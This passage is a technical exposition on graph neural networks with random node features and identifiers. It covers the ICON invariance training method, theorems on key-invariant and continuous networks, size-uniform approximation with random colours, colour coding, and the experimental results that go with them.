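These theorems suggest penalising dependence on the identifiers only at the end of the network. The training method ICON, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues propose, runs the network on each training graph with two independent draws of random features. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the resulting final vectors of all $n$ nodes, with $d$ coordinates each, before the classifier. The loss is

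$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\frac{1}{n\,d}\,\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert^2 .$$

The task loss uses only the predictions from the first draw. The second term is the average squared difference between corresponding coordinates. A network could make this term zero by ignoring the random features, but the task loss would stay high if the task requires them.

Redrawing the features already discourages variation to some extent. Suppose that a network outputs a single number $f$, that the correct value is $y$, and that the task loss is the squared error. Its average over draws is

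$$\mathbb E\big[(f-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb E[f]-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The squared difference between two independent outputs averages $2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$. If ICON applied its extra term directly to $f$, it would therefore triple the penalty on variation.

The extra term depends on the scale of the final vectors. Dividing them all by 10 and multiplying the classifier's weights by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the term by a factor of 100. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, limits this rescaling. When Bechler-Speicher and colleagues reduced weight decay to a tenth of its usual strength, ICON still produced much higher invariance ratios than ordinary training.

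Each training step takes two to three times as long, because the network processes every graph twice. The 2024 version of the method could also draw several candidates for the second set of features and use the one that changed the final vectors most. On the triangle task, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 90.1%.

### Finding triangles

The triangle task used 100 artificial graphs of 100 nodes each. A program built each graph one node at a time, linking each new node to two existing ones and favouring nodes that already had many links. The networks were trained on some of these graphs, then tested on new ones and on denser graphs, where each new node received three links. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the invariance ratio on test nodes.

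| Network | Input | New graphs | Denser graphs | Invariance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphConv | constant | 75.35 | 53.70 | 1 by design |
| GraphConv | random features | 74.87 | 57.02 | 0.93 |
| GraphConv | random features, ICON | 88.45 | 78.20 | 1.00 |
| GIN | constant | 76.10 | 56.29 | 1 by design |
| GIN | random features | 72.15 | 55.01 | 0.94 |
| GIN | random features, ICON | 90.95 | 71.20 | 0.99 |
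| Graph attention | constant | 74.99 | 56.07 | 1 by design |
| Graph attention | random features | 71.20 | 58.92 | 0.88 |
| Graph attention | random features, ICON | 89.71 | 79.30 | 1.00 |

The networks with constant features scored about 75% because node degrees vary widely in these graphs, which allows an informed guess. Random features alone made all three networks slightly worse on new graphs. GIN's prediction stayed the same in 94% of redraws, so changes between redraws can explain only a small part of its 28% error rate. The larger problem was that the network had not learned from ordinary training to detect when a value returned to its starting node.

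ICON raised GIN's accuracy by almost 19 points over random features and by almost 15 over a constant input. At least for GraphConv, extra draws don't explain the improvement, because Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also gave the ordinary network two draws per training step. ICON still had an error rate of 9%, whereas the three-layer construction would solve the task perfectly.

On EXP and CEXP, the two datasets of logical formulas, both methods reached almost 100% accuracy. ICON needed fewer passes through the data, but its training steps took longer, which offset some of the time saved.

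### Results on real datasets

The next table gives GraphConv's scores with 64 random features. The three molecule scores are ranking probabilities, and the citation and web-page scores are accuracies. The collaboration score is the percentage of true links that the network ranks above the 50th-highest-ranked false link.

| Dataset | No identifiers | Random features | ICON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules: HIV inhibition | 70.27 | 56.44 | 68.59 |
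| Molecules: BACE inhibition | 62.58 | 52.29 | 65.72 |
| Molecules: entry into the brain | 63.39 | 59.08 | 67.02 |
| Citation network | 72.05 | 71.34 | 73.66 |
| Web pages | 32.4 | 28.9 | 34.8 |
| Collaboration network | 46.15 | 40.09 | 48.15 |

On HIV inhibition, ICON recovered most of the loss but still scored below the network without identifiers. It scored higher than that network on the other five datasets.

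Across all five architectures, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues count 23 improvements over no identifiers and 4 ties in 30 comparisons. Their scores match this count only if some of the improvements are smaller than the variation between runs. In the corresponding table for eight random features, ICON's average is higher in 22 comparisons and lower in 8. The difference exceeds the larger of the two standard deviations in 17 of the 22 gains and 2 of the 8 losses. Each average comes from three runs.

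ICON's advantage over ordinary random features is much clearer, since its average is higher in all 30 comparisons. Its gains over using no identifiers are harder to interpret, because accuracy alone does not distinguish between two explanations. ICON may help a network detect useful structure, or it may improve training because noise combined with a penalty discourages overfitting.

### Invariance for all distinct identifiers

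The invariance ratio averages over identifiers that a program is likely to draw. Theorems from 2026 consider a stricter requirement that covers every possible assignment. They concern networks that answer a yes-or-no question about a node, where a positive output means yes and any other output means no. Each node starts with a key, a real number that no other node in the graph has. The network is key-invariant if its answer at each node of every graph is the same for all assignments of distinct keys. The numerical output may change as long as the answer stays the same.

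A question about a node is strongly local if its answer depends only on the part of the graph within $r$ steps of the node, for some fixed $r$. "Does the node lie in a triangle?" is strongly local, while "is the graph connected?" is not. A network with a fixed number of layers and no readout can compute answers only to strongly local questions, because information travels one step per layer.

If the functions in the layers can be arbitrary, key-invariant networks with sum aggregation can answer every strongly local question. The proof requires recovering a multiset of real numbers from a single sum. It uses a Hamel basis, a set $B$ of real numbers such that every real number can be written in exactly one way as a finite sum of members of $B$ with rational coefficients. Because $B$ has as many members as there are real numbers, some function $f$ assigns a different member of $B$ to each real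 number.

1. Each node applies $f$ to its neighbours' numbers and adds up the results. Different multisets always give different sums, since two equal sums would be two ways of writing the same number.
2. The node combines this sum with its own number into a single new number from which it can recover both.
3. After $r$ layers, the node's number encodes everything within $r$ steps. The keys show which reports concern the same node.
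4. A final function reads the answer from this number.

The standard construction of $B$ gives no formula for $f$, so no one could build a network from the theorem. No continuous function can replace $f$.

### When all keys approach one value

Practical networks, such as ReLU networks, use continuous functions, so a tiny change in the input causes only a tiny change in the output. If the answers must also be separated by a margin, with an output of at least 1 for yes and at most 0 for no, then key-invariant networks have exactly the same power as networks without keys.

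The proof compares a triangle with a 6-cycle. Suppose a continuous, key-invariant network answers yes at every node of the triangle and no at every node of the 6-cycle.

1. Choose a small number $\varepsilon>0$. Give the triangle's nodes the keys $1+\varepsilon$, $1+2\varepsilon$ and $1+3\varepsilon$, and give the 6-cycle's nodes the keys from $1+\varepsilon$ to $1+6\varepsilon$.
2. The keys are distinct for every $\varepsilon$, so the output is always at least 1 on the triangle and at most 0 on the 6-cycle.
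3. Let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. All keys approach 1, and by continuity the outputs approach those that the network gives when every key equals 1.
4. A limit of numbers that are at least 1 is itself at least 1, and a limit of numbers that are at most 0 is at most 0. The network must therefore still separate the two graphs when every key is 1.
5. That is a constant input, for which colour refinement gives all nodes of both graphs the same colour, so the outputs must be equal. This is a contradiction.

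The same reasoning shows that, on every graph, replacing all keys with 1 leaves the network's answers unchanged. The argument requires only that the output on each graph depends continuously on the keys, so it also applies to networks with attention, means, maxima or a readout.

### Answers without a margin

Without a margin, the outputs for yes may shrink towards 0 as keys approach each other. The output in the limit then means no, so step 4 fails. This leaves a continuous network with some additional power.

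One example uses two graphs. The first is a triangle with an extra node attached to node 1. The second is a 6-cycle, numbered in order, with one extra node attached to node 1 and another to node 4. The cycle nodes with an extra neighbour have degree 3, as does node 1 of the triangle. Colour refinement gives node 2 the same colour in both graphs, because the second graph covers the first by wrapping around it twice.

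In both graphs, exactly one step from node 2 leads to a node of degree 3, which is node 1. Exactly one two-step walk from node 2 also ends at a node of degree 3, which is node 1 in the triangle graph and node 4 in the 6-cycle graph. A network can collect the keys of the degree-3 nodes reached after one step and after two steps, and output the absolute difference between them.

| Keys of nodes 1 and 4 | Output at node 2, triangle graph | Output at node 2, 6-cycle graph |
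|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.501 | 0 | 0.001 |

The triangle graph has no node of degree 3 besides node 1, so the network always outputs 0 for it, meaning no. For the 6-cycle graph, the output is positive whenever the keys are distinct, meaning yes. A full version of the network first checks that there is only one walk of each kind. Multiplying the output by a large number does not create a margin, because for any factor, some keys are close enough together to cancel it.

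A continuous network cannot answer the opposite question, where the correct answer is yes for the triangle graph and no for the 6-cycle graph. If each node of the 6-cycle graph has the same key as the node it covers, the network gives the same positive output at node 2 in both graphs. Changing the repeated keys slightly makes them distinct, but by continuity the output stays positive, so the network wrongly answers yes for the 6-cycle graph. A continuous network can therefore confirm that two walks end at different nodes but not that they end at the same node. This rules out finding triangles, because a triangle is a walk that returns to its start after three steps.

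The additional power also disappears if the network must never output exactly 0. Each node of a covering graph must then get the same answer, yes or no, as the node it maps to. Frank Leighton proved in 1982 that if two nodes of connected graphs have the same colours in every round, then some finite graph covers both graphs and has a node that maps to both of them. The two nodes must therefore get the same answer as that node, and so the same answer as each other.

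It is still an open question whether keys add any power to plain ReLU networks without a margin. The network in the example also uses the sigmoid function, which maps every key to a number between 0 and 1, so the network can cancel the keys of nodes without the required degree. If the keys already lie in a bounded interval, ReLU alone is enough, and keys do add power.

### Functions that jump

A step function, which returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, can test exactly whether two keys differ, which a continuous function cannot do. Applied to the difference between the keys, it returns 1 if they differ, however slightly, and 0 if they are equal. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a test for equality. The limit argument fails because the output can jump from 1 to 0 when the keys become equal.

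With sum aggregation, networks that combine squaring with piecewise linear functions that may jump can recognise any given connected graph. Squaring lets a node check whether several numbers are equal without comparing each pair. For any $m$ numbers $y_1,\dots,y_m$,

$$m\sum_i y_i^2\ \ge\ \Big(\sum_i y_i\Big)^2,$$

and the two sides are equal only if all the numbers are. For 3 and 3, both sides are 36. For 3 and 5, they are 68 and 64. Training such networks is difficult, however, because a step function has slope zero everywhere except at the jump and gives gradient-based training no direction in which to improve.

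A network with maximum aggregation and constant features cannot tell whether a node has one neighbour or two. If the nodes have keys, the network can subtract the smallest key among the neighbours from the largest, and the difference is positive exactly when there are at least two neighbours. Applying a step function to this difference gives a single layer whose output does not depend on the keys. The theorem that invariance in every layer removes all benefit from keys therefore does not extend to maximum aggregation.

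Networks with maximum aggregation and piecewise linear functions that may be discontinuous can also recognise any given connected graph. But key-invariant networks with maximum aggregation cannot determine whether a node has an even number of neighbours, even if their layers use arbitrary functions. A network with sum aggregation can do this without any keys.

### Keeping identifiers apart

The limit argument appears to contradict the three-layer triangle network of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, which they state works for every set of distinct real identifiers, with a margin between its outputs of 0 and 1. Their proof represents the identifiers by vectors that are linearly independent for every such set, but counting common neighbours requires the vectors to be nearly perpendicular. Linearly independent vectors can still point in almost the same direction, and a continuous function necessarily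 produces such vectors when two identifiers are almost equal.

Suppose, for example, that the inner product of the vectors for identifiers $x$ and $y$ is $1-100\,|x-y|$ or 0, whichever is larger. The network counts correctly if all identifiers are at least 0.01 apart. Now give the nodes of a 6-cycle the identifiers 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.201, 0.501 and 0.801, in order. The first node shares no neighbour with either of the nodes next to it, so its total should be 0. But each of its two edges contributes 0.9, because the inner product is 0.9 for 0.5 and 0.501, and also for 0.8 and 0.801. The total is 1.8, close to the value of 2 at a triangle node, so a threshold of 1 gives the wrong answer. A steeper function would work for these identifiers but fail for closer ones.

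For each set of identifiers, some choice of functions and threshold therefore works, but no single choice works for all sets. The theorem shows this for every continuous design, including all ReLU networks.

The difficulty disappears if there is a fixed minimum distance between identifiers. Continuous networks with sum aggregation and a margin can then answer every strongly local question, because a continuous function can rise from 0 to 1 within the gap between two identifiers. The integers from 1 to $n$ are at least 1 apart, and distinct numbers with six decimal places are at least a millionth apart. With such identifiers, the triangle network is correct and invariant.

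Random features have no guaranteed minimum gap between nodes, but very small gaps are unlikely. If each of $n$ nodes draws one number uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that at least two of the numbers are less than $\varepsilon$ apart is at most $n(n-1)\varepsilon$. For 100 nodes and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, this bound is just under 1%. To be right in the other 99% of draws, a network may have to respond fully to a difference of one millionth, which requires very large weights or many layers.

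Several random features per node make this much easier. If each node draws 64 numbers between 0 and 1, two nodes' vectors are typically 3.3 apart, and the probability that two given vectors are less than 1 apart is below $10^{-19}$. A network can therefore separate practically all draws without being sensitive to tiny differences.

The limit argument does not contradict the theorem that random features are universal on graphs of a fixed size, because that theorem allows a small probability of error, so the network may fail when values are too close together. Gonon and colleagues treat fixed identifiers in random order as a special case of random features, and their results cover both because the values need to be distinct only with high probability. Similarly, a network trained with ICON can have a measured invariance ratio of 1 and still use its identifiers, since the draws that would change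 its answers may be too rare to appear in 10,000 redraws.

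## One network for graphs of every size, 2026

The universality theorems for random features assume a maximum number of nodes, and the network can depend on that maximum. But a network trained on small graphs often has to work on larger ones, where the random values lie closer together. If each of $n$ nodes gets a random number between 0 and 1, the two closest numbers typically differ by about $1/n^2$, which is 0.0001 for 100 nodes and 0.00000001 for 10,000. A network that uses these values to tell all nodes apart therefore needs more precision as graphs grow.

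The proofs have the same requirement, because the number of possible values must grow in proportion to $n^2$ to keep the chance of a match the same. *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) considers a separate network for each $n$ and shows that one can round the random values to a number of bits proportional to $n$, which still has no upper limit. Nerem and colleagues ask what one network with fixed weights can compute on graphs of every size.

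### Size-uniform approximation

Let $F(G,x)$ be a network's output on a graph $G$ whose nodes have the random values $x$, and let $\overline F(G)$ be its average over all draws. Networks of a given kind approximate an invariant function $T$ size-uniformly if for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is one network with

$$|\overline F(G)-T(G)|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every graph } G \text{, however large.}$$

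The network may depend on $\varepsilon$ but not on the number of nodes. Networks are size-uniformly universal if such a network exists for every invariant function on the set of all graphs.

Nerem's group studies networks whose sensitivity to the random values has a limit that does not depend on the graph's size. This is a Lipschitz condition. For some number $L$, every graph and every two assignments $x$ and $x'$ of values must satisfy

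$$|F(G,x)-F(G,x')|\le L\,\max_v\lVert x_v-x'_v\rVert .$$

Many standard networks meet this condition. If every neighbour's vector changes by at most $\delta$ in each coordinate, then their mean, maximum and minimum also change by at most $\delta$. The layer's weights multiply the change by a fixed factor, and neither ReLU nor a mean readout increases it. With three layers and all weights equal to 1, each layer at most doubles the change, so $L=2^3=8$. Networks that divide each sum of neighbours' vectors by the number of nodes in the graph also meet the condition.

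A plain sum over $\Delta$ neighbours can change by $\Delta\delta$. The same three layers then have $L=(1+\Delta)^3$, which is 64 for graphs with at most three neighbours per node and about 126 million for graphs with up to 500. Networks with plain sums therefore meet the condition only on graphs of bounded degree.

### Finitely many random colours

Under this condition, a finite set of values can replace the continuous ones. The proof takes three steps:

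1. Choose finitely many values such that every possible random value lies within $\delta$ of one of them, and round each node's value to the nearest.
2. No node's value moves by more than $\delta$, so the output changes by at most $L\delta$ on every graph and in every draw.
3. The average output therefore also changes by at most $L\delta$.

For numbers between 0 and 1, $m$ evenly spaced values give $\delta=1/(2m)$. With $L=8$, using 400 values changes the average output by at most 0.01, even on a graph of a million nodes, where about 2,500 nodes share each value. Such a network therefore cannot depend on each node having its own value.

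Nerem and colleagues call the remaining values random colours, and they call each run with a fresh draw a trial. The random colours are input features, and colour refinement starts from them.

Two colours are already more useful than a constant input. Give each node $v$ the value $x_v=1$ or $x_v=-1$ at random, and let three layers repeatedly replace each node's value with the mean of its neighbours' values. If $y_v$ is the result, each node outputs $|x_v+y_v|$, and the readout takes the mean. Since $y_v$ lies between $-1$ and 1,

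$$|x_v+y_v|=1+x_vy_v .$$

As in PEARL, products of different nodes' values average to zero, so the average of $x_vy_v$ is the probability that a three-step walk from $v$ returns to $v$. This probability is $1/4$ in a triangle and 0 in a 6-cycle, so the network's average output is 1.25 for two triangles and 1 for a 6-cycle. The averages stay the same for a thousand copies of either graph.

The number of trials needed to estimate an average output does not depend on the graph's size either. If the output always lies between 0 and 1, for example, the mean of 738 trials is within 0.05 of the true average with probability at least 95%.

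### Graph pairs that hide their difference

A fixed number of colours is not enough for every function. Nerem's group proves this with pairs of graphs built from two triangles, a 6-cycle and the gadgets of Cai, Fürer and Immerman:

1. Take $k$ pairs of nodes. In each pair, link one node to all six nodes of two triangles and the other to all six nodes of a 6-cycle.
2. Connect these pairs through a binary tree of gadgets, so that every gadget joins two pairs to a new pair nearer the root. A gadget keeps its edges if one swaps the two nodes in an even number of its three pairs, but not in an odd number.
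3. Attach an extra node to one member of the last pair in graph $A$, and to the other member in graph $B$.

Turning $A$ into $B$ requires a swap in the last pair. The gadgets then force a swap in at least one of the original $k$ pairs. That swap would have to turn two triangles into a 6-cycle, which is impossible, so the graphs are not isomorphic. Each graph has $20k-5$ nodes, and no node has more than eight neighbours.

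Suppose that each node draws one of $q$ equally likely colours. All six nodes of a 6-cycle draw the same colour with probability $q^{-5}$, and so do the six nodes of two triangles. If both happen at the same pair, colour refinement cannot tell which side has the triangles. A swap at that pair then leaves no trace, and the gadgets can carry it to the root. One such pair is enough to make the trial useless for distinguishing $A$ from $B$. The probability that a trial avoids this at all $k$ pairs is

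$$\big(1-q^{-10}\big)^k .$$

Consider a test that receives $s$ trials from each of two graphs and has to decide whether both are the same member of the pair. To be right with probability at least $2/3$ in every case, it needs

$$s\ \ge\ \tfrac13\,\big(1-q^{-10}\big)^{-k}.$$

With two colours, the formula requires no more than one trial for graphs below about 22,500 nodes, about 5,800 for 200,000 nodes and about 102 million for 400,000. With three colours, it requires no more than one even at 400,000 nodes, but for any fixed number of colours the number of trials eventually grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

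The bound applies to every way of combining the trials, and it holds even when colour refinement runs until the colour classes stop changing, so extra layers do not help. It also holds after adding one node linked to all the others, which brings every two nodes within two steps of each other, so the limit is not caused by long distances.

Size-uniform universality fails for the function $T$ that equals 1 on every graph $B$ in this family and 0 on all other graphs. Suppose one network with a fixed $L$ approximates $T$ with an error below $1/4$. Its average outputs on $A$ and $B$ then differ by more than $1/2$ for every $k$. Rounding its random values to a large enough finite set of colours changes each average by at most $1/8$, so the averages still differ by more than $1/4$. A fixed number of trials can detect this difference, but for large $k$, telling $A$ and $B$ apart takes more trials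 than that.

This does not contradict universality at a fixed size. If every node of an $n$-node graph draws from $3n^2$ colours, a single trial on each graph is enough for the test, because with probability at least $2/3$ the nodes within each of the two graphs all have distinct colours. For 75 nodes that is 16,875 colours, and the number grows with the size of the graph.

### Colours, trials and k-WL

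On these graphs, colours are much more effective than trials. The bound on $s$ implies

$$q^{10}\ln(3s)\ge k .$$

When the graph doubles in size, this inequality still holds if the number of colours increases by about 7%, a factor of $2^{1/10}$. Maintaining it by changing only the trials requires squaring $3s$.

However, neither trials nor colours ever become redundant. For every $s\ge2$, Nerem and colleagues construct a pair of graphs that can be distinguished with the required reliability using two colours and $s$ trials, but not $s-1$ trials. For any fixed number of trials, they also construct pairs that become distinguishable at that reliability only when one more colour is added.

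Random colours and k-WL each separate graphs that the other cannot. For every $k\ge2$, two random colours and one trial are enough to separate some pair of graphs that k-WL cannot. The construction starts with two suitable $n$-node graphs that k-WL cannot tell apart and attaches a path of about $\log_2(3n^2)$ new nodes to every original node. Each node on a path draws 0 or 1, and together the draws form a binary identifier for the original node. For $n=1{,}000$, each path has 22 nodes, and the probability that any two identifiers match is at most 12%. A network can use the identifiers to reconstruct the original graph, but its width and weights depend on the pair, so this is not one network for all sizes.

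Conversely, 2-WL separates every pair $A$ and $B$ above, while random colours, for any fixed number of colours and trials, fail on large enough pairs. Each triangle node lies in three triangles and each 6-cycle node in two, counting triangles formed with the attached node. 2-WL detects this difference and can propagate it through the gadgets to the root.

### Colour coding

Some useful patterns need only a fixed number of colours and trials. Colour coding, a method that Alon, Yuster and Zwick published in 1995, finds paths and other small trees. A message-passing network can use it to determine whether a path of four nodes starts at a given node:

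1. Each node draws one of four colours and stores the set that contains only this colour.
2. In each of three rounds, a node takes all of its neighbours' sets that lack its own colour, adds its own colour to each, and keeps the results in place of its old sets.
3. After the third round, the node answers yes if it holds the set of all four colours.

A set of four colours can only come from a walk through four differently coloured nodes. Such a walk cannot repeat a node, so the method never reports a four-node path that doesn't exist. A network with constant features gives the same answer for two triangles and a 6-cycle. With this method, no node in the triangles can collect more than three colours, while every node in the 6-cycle is the end of two four-node paths.

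The method can miss a path if two of its nodes draw the same colour. Of the $4^4=256$ ways to colour four nodes, $4!=24$ use four different colours, so one trial finds a given path with probability $24/256$, or 9.4%. In general, a tree of $k$ nodes needs $k$ colours and

$$s=\Big\lceil\frac{k^k}{k!}\ln\frac1\alpha\Big\rceil$$

trials to keep the probability of missing it at a given node below $\alpha$. For a four-node path and $\alpha=0.05$, this gives $10.67\times3.00$, rounded up to 32 trials. The probability of missing the path in all 32 is $(1-24/256)^{32}$, or 4.3%. None of these numbers depends on the size of the graph.

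A coordinate-wise maximum can merge the neighbours' sets if each coordinate records whether a node holds a particular set. The guarantee therefore needs no limit on degrees. The earlier theorem of Sato and colleagues on local patterns does need one, but it also covers patterns with cycles. The number of trials rises quickly with the size of the tree, and a ten-node tree needs 8,256 for the same 5%. The guarantee applies to each node separately, so in a graph where a million nodes start such a path, the network can be expected to miss up to 43,000 of them.

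### Training on small graphs

A theorem by Nerem and colleagues gives conditions under which training on finitely many graphs guarantees accuracy on graphs of every size. Graphs that are similar under the network's computation must have similar target values, and the training set must contain a graph close to every possible one. The proof also requires an extremely small average training error, below 0.000025 for 1,000 training graphs and a tolerance of 0.1. The theorem builds on a framework from *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026), which also tests trained networks on shortest-path problems with 64 and 1,024 nodes.

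In the experiments, each network had to find only the bridges (edges whose removal disconnects their two ends) with exactly 4, 5 or 6 nodes on the smaller side. The networks were trained on random graphs of 16 or 32 nodes and tested on graphs of 512 nodes. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on these bridges and on all other edges. A network with constant features and maximum aggregation scores 50%, because it gives every edge the same answer. The table shows the results with random colours and 16 trials. Precision is the share of reported edges that are correct.

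| Nodes on smaller side | Balanced accuracy, 2 colours | Balanced accuracy, 32 colours | Precision, 2 colours | Precision, 32 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.5% | 99.8% | 42.3% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 91.4% | 98.6% | 11.9% | 56.7% |
| 6 | 91.0% | 93.6% | 8.2% | 13.5% |

The error rose only slightly on larger graphs. With 32 colours and six nodes on the smaller side, the balanced error was 5.7% on graphs of 32 nodes and 6.4% on graphs of 512. The balanced error was low despite many false alarms, because only 324 of roughly 24,600 test edges were correct answers for that size. The network also reported 93% of the bridges with seven nodes on the smaller side and 70% of those with five. It had learned to find bridges that cut off a small part of the graph, but not to count the nodes in that part reliably.

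Another experiment varied colours and trials together. The task was to find a ten-node tree consisting of a root, its three neighbours and two more neighbours of each of those three. All training and test graphs had 24 nodes with three neighbours each, so this experiment did not test larger graphs than those used in training. Half of the tested nodes were roots of such a tree. The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs.

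| Colours | 1 trial | 16 trials | 64 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.5% | 59.3% | 63.4% |
| 8 | 62.6% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| 64 | 70.6% | 90.3% | 99.4% |

More colours and more trials both helped, as the theory suggests. Ten given nodes all draw different colours in 48% of trials with 64 colours, but in only 0.04% with ten colours, so extra colours can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Training was less reliable with eight colours and 64 trials, where the error ranged from 1.3% to 25.7% between runs.

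### Rounding the features of trained networks

To test the quantisation theorem, Nerem's group trained networks with continuous random features and then rounded each feature to one of two values without retraining. On EXP, the dataset of logical formulas, rounding lowered accuracy from 98.68% to 98.62% with one random number per node, and from 97.90% to 97.83% with 64.

The result for one number is more informative, because two values in each of 64 coordinates still allow $2^{64}$ combinations, enough for practically every node to keep its own identifier. With a single two-valued number, about half the nodes in a graph share each value, and the network still detects the structure that determines the answer. But EXP graphs have at most 64 nodes, and the test graphs were no larger than the training graphs.

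The triangle task of Sato and colleagues does test networks on larger graphs than they were trained on. A network trained on graphs of 20 nodes scored 93.98 on graphs of 100 nodes, and 93.35 after rounding to two values. Guessing scores 50 on this scale, and a perfect score is 100.

### Optimal values on tree-like graphs

A single network can also estimate some properties that depend on the whole graph. One is the maximum cut, the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when every node is placed in one of them. *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) proves that one network with random features and fixed weights can estimate this number divided by $n$ on graphs of every size with bounded degree and bounded treewidth, to any chosen accuracy and with any chosen probability below 1. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a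 tree, and is 1 for trees with at least one edge and 2 for cycles.

Removing a small share of the edges splits such a graph into pieces whose size does not depend on $n$. On a long cycle, removing one edge in every 100 leaves paths of 100 nodes and changes the maximum cut by at most 0.01 per node. The network uses the random values as priorities, so that nearby nodes compute the same split. Each node then computes the best solution for its own piece, and the readout averages the results.

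The pairs $A$ and $B$ also have bounded degree and treewidth, but they do not contradict this theorem. They differ only in where one edge attaches, so their maximum cuts differ by at most 1, which is negligible after dividing by $n$.

The method fails on expanders, graphs in which every group of up to half the nodes has many edges to the rest. Le and Weber construct graphs from such components and show that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log K$, where $K$ measures the size of the components. With fewer layers, a network with bounded node vectors and a mean readout cannot distinguish graphs that can be properly coloured with two colours from graphs in which every two-colouring leaves a fixed share of edges joining nodes of the same colour. Their positive theorem gives weights for tree-like graphs, but it is not yet known whether training can find such weights.

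### Networks outside the Lipschitz condition

The negative result of Nerem and colleagues does not cover networks that become more sensitive as graphs grow. One example is a network that uses plain sums on graphs of unbounded degree, such as GIN on Reddit threads. If the value at each of a million neighbours changes by 0.000001, their sum can change by 1. The result also does not cover networks with step functions, whose output can jump.

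*How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on continuous key-invariant networks. Random colours avoid these limits because only the average output has to be right. The two-colour network above gives different average outputs for two triangles and a 6-cycle, although a single trial may give both graphs the same output. Using the average also rules out tie-breaking tasks such as leader election.

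The condition doesn't cover recurrent networks whose number of rounds grows with the graph. If each round can double a difference, 50 rounds can multiply it by about $10^{15}$, so no fixed $L$ works for all sizes. Rosenbluth and Grohe prove that recurrent networks with random features can express every graph algorithm on connected graphs, so some such network distinguishes $A$ from $B$ at every size. But it needs random values with enough digits to separate the nodes, and the number required grows with the graph.
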